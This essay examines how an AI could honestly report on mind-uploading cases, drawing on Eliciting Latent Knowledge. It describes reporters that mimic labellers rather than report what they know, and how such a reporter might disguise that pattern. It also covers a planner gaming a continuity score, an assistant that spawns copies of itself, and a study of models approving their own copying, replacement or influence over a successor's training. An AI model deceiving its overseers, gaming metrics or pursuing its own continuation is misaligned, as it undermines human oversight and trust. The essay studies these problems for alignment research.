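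The AI can answer her without disputing her belief in souls. It can say, "If you are a soul, I can't tell whether that soul would go with the emulation. If being you is a matter of your brain and your psychology, I have already told you what will happen to both." This takes longer than a verdict, and a frightened patient may not want to hear it. But it lets her apply the report to what she believes, without the AI telling her that Parfit's theory is correct.

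Ada could also make the opposite mistake and take "there is no answer" to mean "there is nothing to lose". The AI should therefore never give this answer without saying that the scanner will destroy her brain.

### Labels that depend on a theory of identity

ARC's basic training strategy uses questions that people can answer with confidence. People are often confident about uploads, but their confidence can come from theories that contradict one another. Suppose a company hires labellers who think uploading is a form of death, as did most of the philosophers who answered Bourget and Chalmers's question about it. They label case after case "no, this is not the same person". A human simulator learns to predict what the labellers would say. When Ada asks about (b), it gives her their theory as if it had found the answer in her scan.

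Christiano and colleagues propose a more forgiving way to score answers. The trainers take the reporter's answer and produce an alternative answer to the same question. The loss, which is the penalty that training reduces, is 1 if the reporter's answer is unambiguously worse than the alternative and 0 otherwise. The table applies this rule to some possible answers about (b).

| Reporter's answer | Alternative | Unambiguously worse? | Loss |
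|---|---|---|---|
| "The scanner will leave your brain intact." | "The scanner will destroy your brain." | Yes | 1 |
| "The emulation will be you." | "The emulation will not be you." | No, if the labellers recognise that the theories conflict | 0 |
| "The emulation will not be you." | "The emulation will be you." | No, for the same reason | 0 |
| "There is no answer." | "The emulation will be you." | No, for the same reason | 0 |

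If the trainers had rewarded exact agreement with the labels, a reporter that copied the labellers' theory would have scored better than one that didn't. The forgiving rule gives a reporter no advantage for copying that theory on contested questions, but still penalizes it for getting the facts about the scanner wrong.

One limitation is that few predictions about uncertain events are unambiguously worse than their alternatives. If the diamond stays in the vault, a reporter's prediction that it had a 10% chance of staying is not clearly worse than a prediction of 90%. The trainers can avoid this problem by having the predictor generate one complete possible situation at a time and asking about that. In Ada's case, they could generate a hundred possible futures, ask in each one whether the emulation has her memory of the holiday, and count the yeses.

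A harder problem arises if all the labellers are sure of the same theory. They will then mark "the emulation will be you" as unambiguously wrong, and the rule will penalise that answer. Christiano and colleagues suggest training another AI to point out ways a label could be mistaken. It might remind the labellers that their "no" assumes a person can't outlive her brain. If they become unsure and give no judgement, this does little harm as long as enough confident labels remain for training.

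"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also suggests finding the few examples that most affect whether training produces an honest reporter, then checking or discarding them. If 10,000 examples are enough to train an honest reporter, the training can tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000. This should help with occasional mistakes, such as failing to notice a fake diamond. It is less promising when labellers share a mistaken theory, which could affect every label about uploads. The examples singled out for checking might then be the ones whose labellers disagreed with the theory.

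Christiano and colleagues don't regard bad labels as the main obstacle, because a human simulator and a direct translator would score the same even with perfect labels. They note that some others have treated label errors as the core difficulty, and that Eliezer Yudkowsky expects such errors to cause trouble for sufficiently powerful AI.

The rule also doesn't teach the AI to give Ada a relation report rather than an identity verdict, since both get a loss of 0. "There is no answer" gets 0 too, which could encourage the AI to say it when it doesn't know. The trainers could tell labellers to treat an answer as clearly worse if it leaves out something Ada needs to know, such as the destruction of her brain. To test whether the reporter has learned a theory of identity, they could train two reporters on the same predictor, using labels from people with opposed views of identity. If the two gave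 different verdicts about (b), the difference would have to come from the labels or the training, since both would use the same predictor.

### Where a concept stops applying

A reporter that gives a plain yes in ordinary cases and a relation report in strange ones has to recognise which cases are strange. Suppose a surgical AI finds a plan that would turn a sick dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. All its organs would work. But the molecules of living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and the reversed dog would starve because it couldn't digest any food on Earth. Its owner has never heard of this and asks only whether the dog will be healthy after the operation. If the AI stretches "healthy" to cover the reversed dog, it will say yes.

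Ideally, the reporter would refuse to stretch the word that far. But it shouldn't refuse whenever the dog's geometry changes, because moving the dog across the room or turning it round does no harm. A general ban on mirror images would also be wrong, since nobody minds if the diamond in the vault is reversed. The difference depends on what people value about dogs and diamonds, so the reporter seems to need some knowledge of human values to tell when a concept no longer applies. A programmer could add a special rule about mirror-image dogs, but the next unfamiliar operation would raise the same problem.

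A more general version of this argument starts with a training method that uses correct labels for some easy cases and guarantees two things. The resulting reporter never answers yes when the true answer is no, and it correctly answers yes in at least one case outside the easy set. The trainers could add that case to their labels and run the method again. If the guarantees held every time, repeating this could extend the reporter to harder and harder cases, eventually including ones in which the answer depends on what people value. But the first labels covered only plain matters of fact, so it is unclear how the reporter could have learned about values. This does not prove that such a method is impossible.

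One reply is that the reporter could learn a limited set of clear cases and answer "ambiguous" for everything else. If a machine took the diamond apart molecule by molecule and rebuilt it, the reporter wouldn't have to say whether the diamond in the vault was the same one. A planner that needed a definite yes would reject that plan and choose one that kept the diamond in one piece.

This is a good reply for the vault, but the reporter still has to know when to say "ambiguous". Someone who doesn't know the biology won't see that the reversed dog is a doubtful case. Asking several plain questions instead of one broad one would help. If the reporter says that the dog will be healthy but won't be able to eat, the owner will see that something is wrong. Ada could likewise ask whether the emulation will be well, whether it will be able to taste food, and whether someone else will be able to pause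 it.

Avoiding ambiguous cases could also harm Ada. A planner that ruled them out would never recommend (b), and perhaps not (a) either. If she is dying, all its other plans may end in what everyone would agree is her death. A planner that discarded the scan would treat doubtful survival as worth no more than certain death, and Ada might strongly disagree. It should show her the plan with a relation report and let her decide.

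### A planner that maximises a continuity score

A continuity score can do more harm as a goal than it does in a report. Suppose a planner compares Ada's possible futures by the share of her present psychological connections that each preserves. A copy made today scores 0.99. Ada herself, after four years of study, scores 0.80, because she has dropped some habits, revised several beliefs, and forgotten a good deal. The planner therefore prefers the future with the copy to the one in which Ada studies and grows.

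The comparison is unfair because the planner scores the copy today and the student in four years' time. If the emulation went on living, it would change too. But using the same date for both wouldn't solve the problem. At the rate supposed earlier, with 70% of connections surviving each decade, Ada would score about 0.87 after four ordinary years, so the planner would still rank not studying above studying. If it counted stored memories, it might rank a scan on a disk highest, because a scan that is never run loses no memories.

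In *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships*, Ru (2026) proposes continuity as a design objective for robots that people live with for years. Ru accepts that such a robot will change, but wants its owner to be able to understand the changes as happening to the same individual, even after an update or a move to a new body. Ru also suggests that owners don't simply count how many features have survived, and that some features may matter more to them than others, depending partly on the history they share with the robot. These are conjectures for researchers to test. If Ada's sister judges an emulation in a similar way, a copy with a score of 0.99 could still disappoint her because it has lost all their private jokes.

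A planner that measured continuity by interviewing the emulation could also raise the score without preserving anything, by producing an emulation that was certain it was Ada. Christiano and colleagues worry about a similar problem, in which an AI makes future people easy to please instead of making their lives go well. They suggest separating the person who judges a possible future from the people who live in it. Ada could judge the emulation's future today, from plain answers about what would happen, so the planner would gain nothing by making the emulation say it was Ada.

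But Ada might not recognise every harmful influence. In another example from Christiano and colleagues, a man watches a ten-second advertisement designed by a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible, and five years later he devotes himself to making them. Nothing in those five years looks wrong to him. They suggest he compare himself with the many versions of himself who might have watched other advertisements. If nearly all of them think filling the world with paperclips is a bad idea, he has reason to distrust his own view. Ada could likewise compare how she might turn out after different courses of study, and be suspicious if only the course chosen by the planner made her long to be copied.

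Christiano and colleagues also describe a case in which this comparison gives the wrong answer. In it, most mixtures of gases would slowly drive people mad, and ordinary air is one of the few that wouldn't. Most of a person's possible selves would then be mad, and the sane one would look like the exception. Christiano and colleagues would therefore give more weight to conditions like those people are adapted to. This advice is hard to apply to an emulation, because living in a computer is so unlike the conditions people are used to.

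The simplest correction is to give Ada the continuity figures without telling the planner to maximise them. If she wants some protection, she could set a minimum. A minimum of 0.75 would allow both the copy and the four years of study, and she could choose between them for other reasons. Any minimum will sometimes rule out a change she would welcome, so she should be able to waive it. The report should also give the reason she would lose each group of connections. She may be happy to lose an opinion because she learned something, but not because a scanner failed to copy it.

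### A language model's own view of copies

The AI that writes Ada's report may be a language model, and language models are routinely copied. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a user who accepts her AI assistant's offer to speed up her internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, which work with models from other companies. Three months later, FBI agents tell the user that her home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Nobody can say which AI was responsible, or whether the assistant and its copies were eighteen agents or one.

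Arbel and his co-authors distinguish two problems of legal responsibility: connecting an AI's action to a human who can answer for it, and picking out AI agents with stable and coherent goals. To solve both, they propose a kind of company that people own and AIs run, with a digital certificate attached to everything it does. The law could then hold one company responsible without deciding how many AIs were inside it.

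Jonathan Birch points out that different data centres may process different steps of a single conversation, so ten exchanges could involve ten separate running copies of a model. He concludes that the companion a user seems to be talking to is an illusion, since only a written record connects the steps. Keeling and Street disagree in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026). They think it plausible that the character exists in the exchange between the user and the model, and that it can be psychologically continuous even if many copies take part. They leave open whether it is conscious.

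A model might carry assumptions about its own copies over to Ada's case. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, tested how such assumptions affect what models say about themselves. They took five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and trained separate versions of each on one of five accounts of what the model's "I" refers to:

- its weights, meaning the exact numbers that training produced
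- the instance, meaning the one process now running
- its model family, including earlier and later versions
- its goal
- its stable preferences

Each account came with 1,200 short question-and-answer dialogues that described what the model was and when it would cease to exist. Hao and Ho removed anything from the dialogues that expressed a wish or judged an outcome to be good or bad. They then described another deployment, running separately with the same parameters, memories, goal and preferences, and asked, "Is that deployment you, or a different individual?" In other scenarios, the model had to approve or reject a plan to replace its current deployment or to copy it. The table gives the average results across the five models.

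| What "I" refers to | Identical deployment "is me" | Approves replacement by an identical deployment | Approves replacement by an unrelated one | Approves a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | Under 1% | 47% | 58% | 15% |
| Weights | 70% | 74% | 18% | 53% |
| Family | 39% | 74% | 28% | 42% |
| Goal | 80% | 95% | 52% | 43% |
| Preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% | 45% |
| Instance | 0% | 11% | 5% | 24% |

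Every version got the same description of the other deployment, but the share of "me" answers ranged from 0% to 83%. This is partly unsurprising, because training had taught the weights versions, for example, that anything with the same weights was them. The question also gave the models no way to say there was no answer. The choices about replacement are more interesting, since the training didn't cover approving or rejecting anything.

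Hao and Ho describe these scenarios as a test of Parfit's claim that continuity can matter without identity, but the scenarios don't separate the two very well. Most versions that accepted an identical replacement had learned to call it "me", while the instance versions, which had learned to call it someone else, usually rejected it. A model that agreed with Parfit could call the copy someone else and still approve the replacement because so much would continue. The untrained models often gave both answers, but on average they approved an unrelated replacement even more often, so they showed no sign of valuing continuity.

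The averages also hide large differences between models. Hao and Ho report that training in any of the four accounts that allow copies made models more willing to copy themselves. But one model, Gemma, approved its own copying 69% of the time before training and only 3% to 12% afterwards. Before training, gpt-oss refused to decide in 28 of 32 responses to the same proposal. The researchers trained each version only once, and all the results come from imaginary scenarios with fixed choices, so it is unclear how the models would behave with real control over their copies.

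Developers may be able to change a model's view of itself with much less effort. According to Hao and Ho, Raymond Douglas and colleagues gave models different identities earlier in 2026 through the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. Douglas and colleagues measured how this affected the identities the models preferred and their behaviour in a test of misalignment. They argued that changing what a model takes itself to be can affect its behaviour as much as changing its goals.

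Neither group asked about human uploads in the experiments that Hao and Ho describe, so it is still a conjecture that a model's view of its own copies would affect what it told Ada. Developers could check by giving the same description of (b) to versions with different self-conceptions. If the versions trained to identify with their weights called the emulation Ada and those trained to identify with an instance didn't, the difference would have to come from the models.

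Leaving out the verdict would remove the most obvious effect, but a model could still influence a report through what it mentions. It could also pass its view on to other models. In another scenario, Hao and Ho's models chose which demonstrations of self-conception to include in a successor's training. Depending on the version, they gave their own view half of the space in 67% to 88% of their responses. Developers who use language models to label questions about uploads should check whether the labels assume a theory of identity, as they would with labels written by people.

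### Testing a reporter

Hao and Ho tested what models choose, not whether models report what they have worked out. Christiano and colleagues described the problem of getting models to report this in 2021. Christiano then thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that a solution could work even in the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* has some ideas for catching a human simulator that could apply to the factual parts of Ada's report. In one example, a robber will take the diamond unless the SmartVault stops him, and the system has taken an innocent-looking action that often leads to tampering with the camera. The predictor assigns a 49% chance to tampering and only a 1% chance to stopping the robber. A person who doesn't understand the action sees a diamond on camera and thinks that tampering and a successful defence are about equally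 likely. Either would explain the picture, so she has little reason to believe that both happened.

A human simulator reproduces this pattern. It reports tampering about 25% of the time and a successful defence about 25% of the time, but it reports both together only 0.5% of the time, compared with about 6% if the two were independent. A direct translator reports tampering 49% of the time and a successful defence 1% of the time. It reports both together about 0.5% of the time, as expected if they are independent. Trainers could penalise the human simulator's pattern, although Christiano and colleagues describe how a bad reporter might learn to disguise it.

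Similarly, an emulation might tell the holiday story correctly either because the scanner captured Ada's memory or because the system reconstructed the story from her sister's photographs. Trainers could look for the same pattern in what a reporter says about these two causes. They could also record part of a brain's contents before scanning it, then check the reporter's answers against that record. Neither method can check the claim "the emulation is Ada", because the record would be the same whether or not the claim was correct. An experiment could still hold the facts about the scan fixed and measure how much the verdict changes with the labels, the wording and the model's view of itself.
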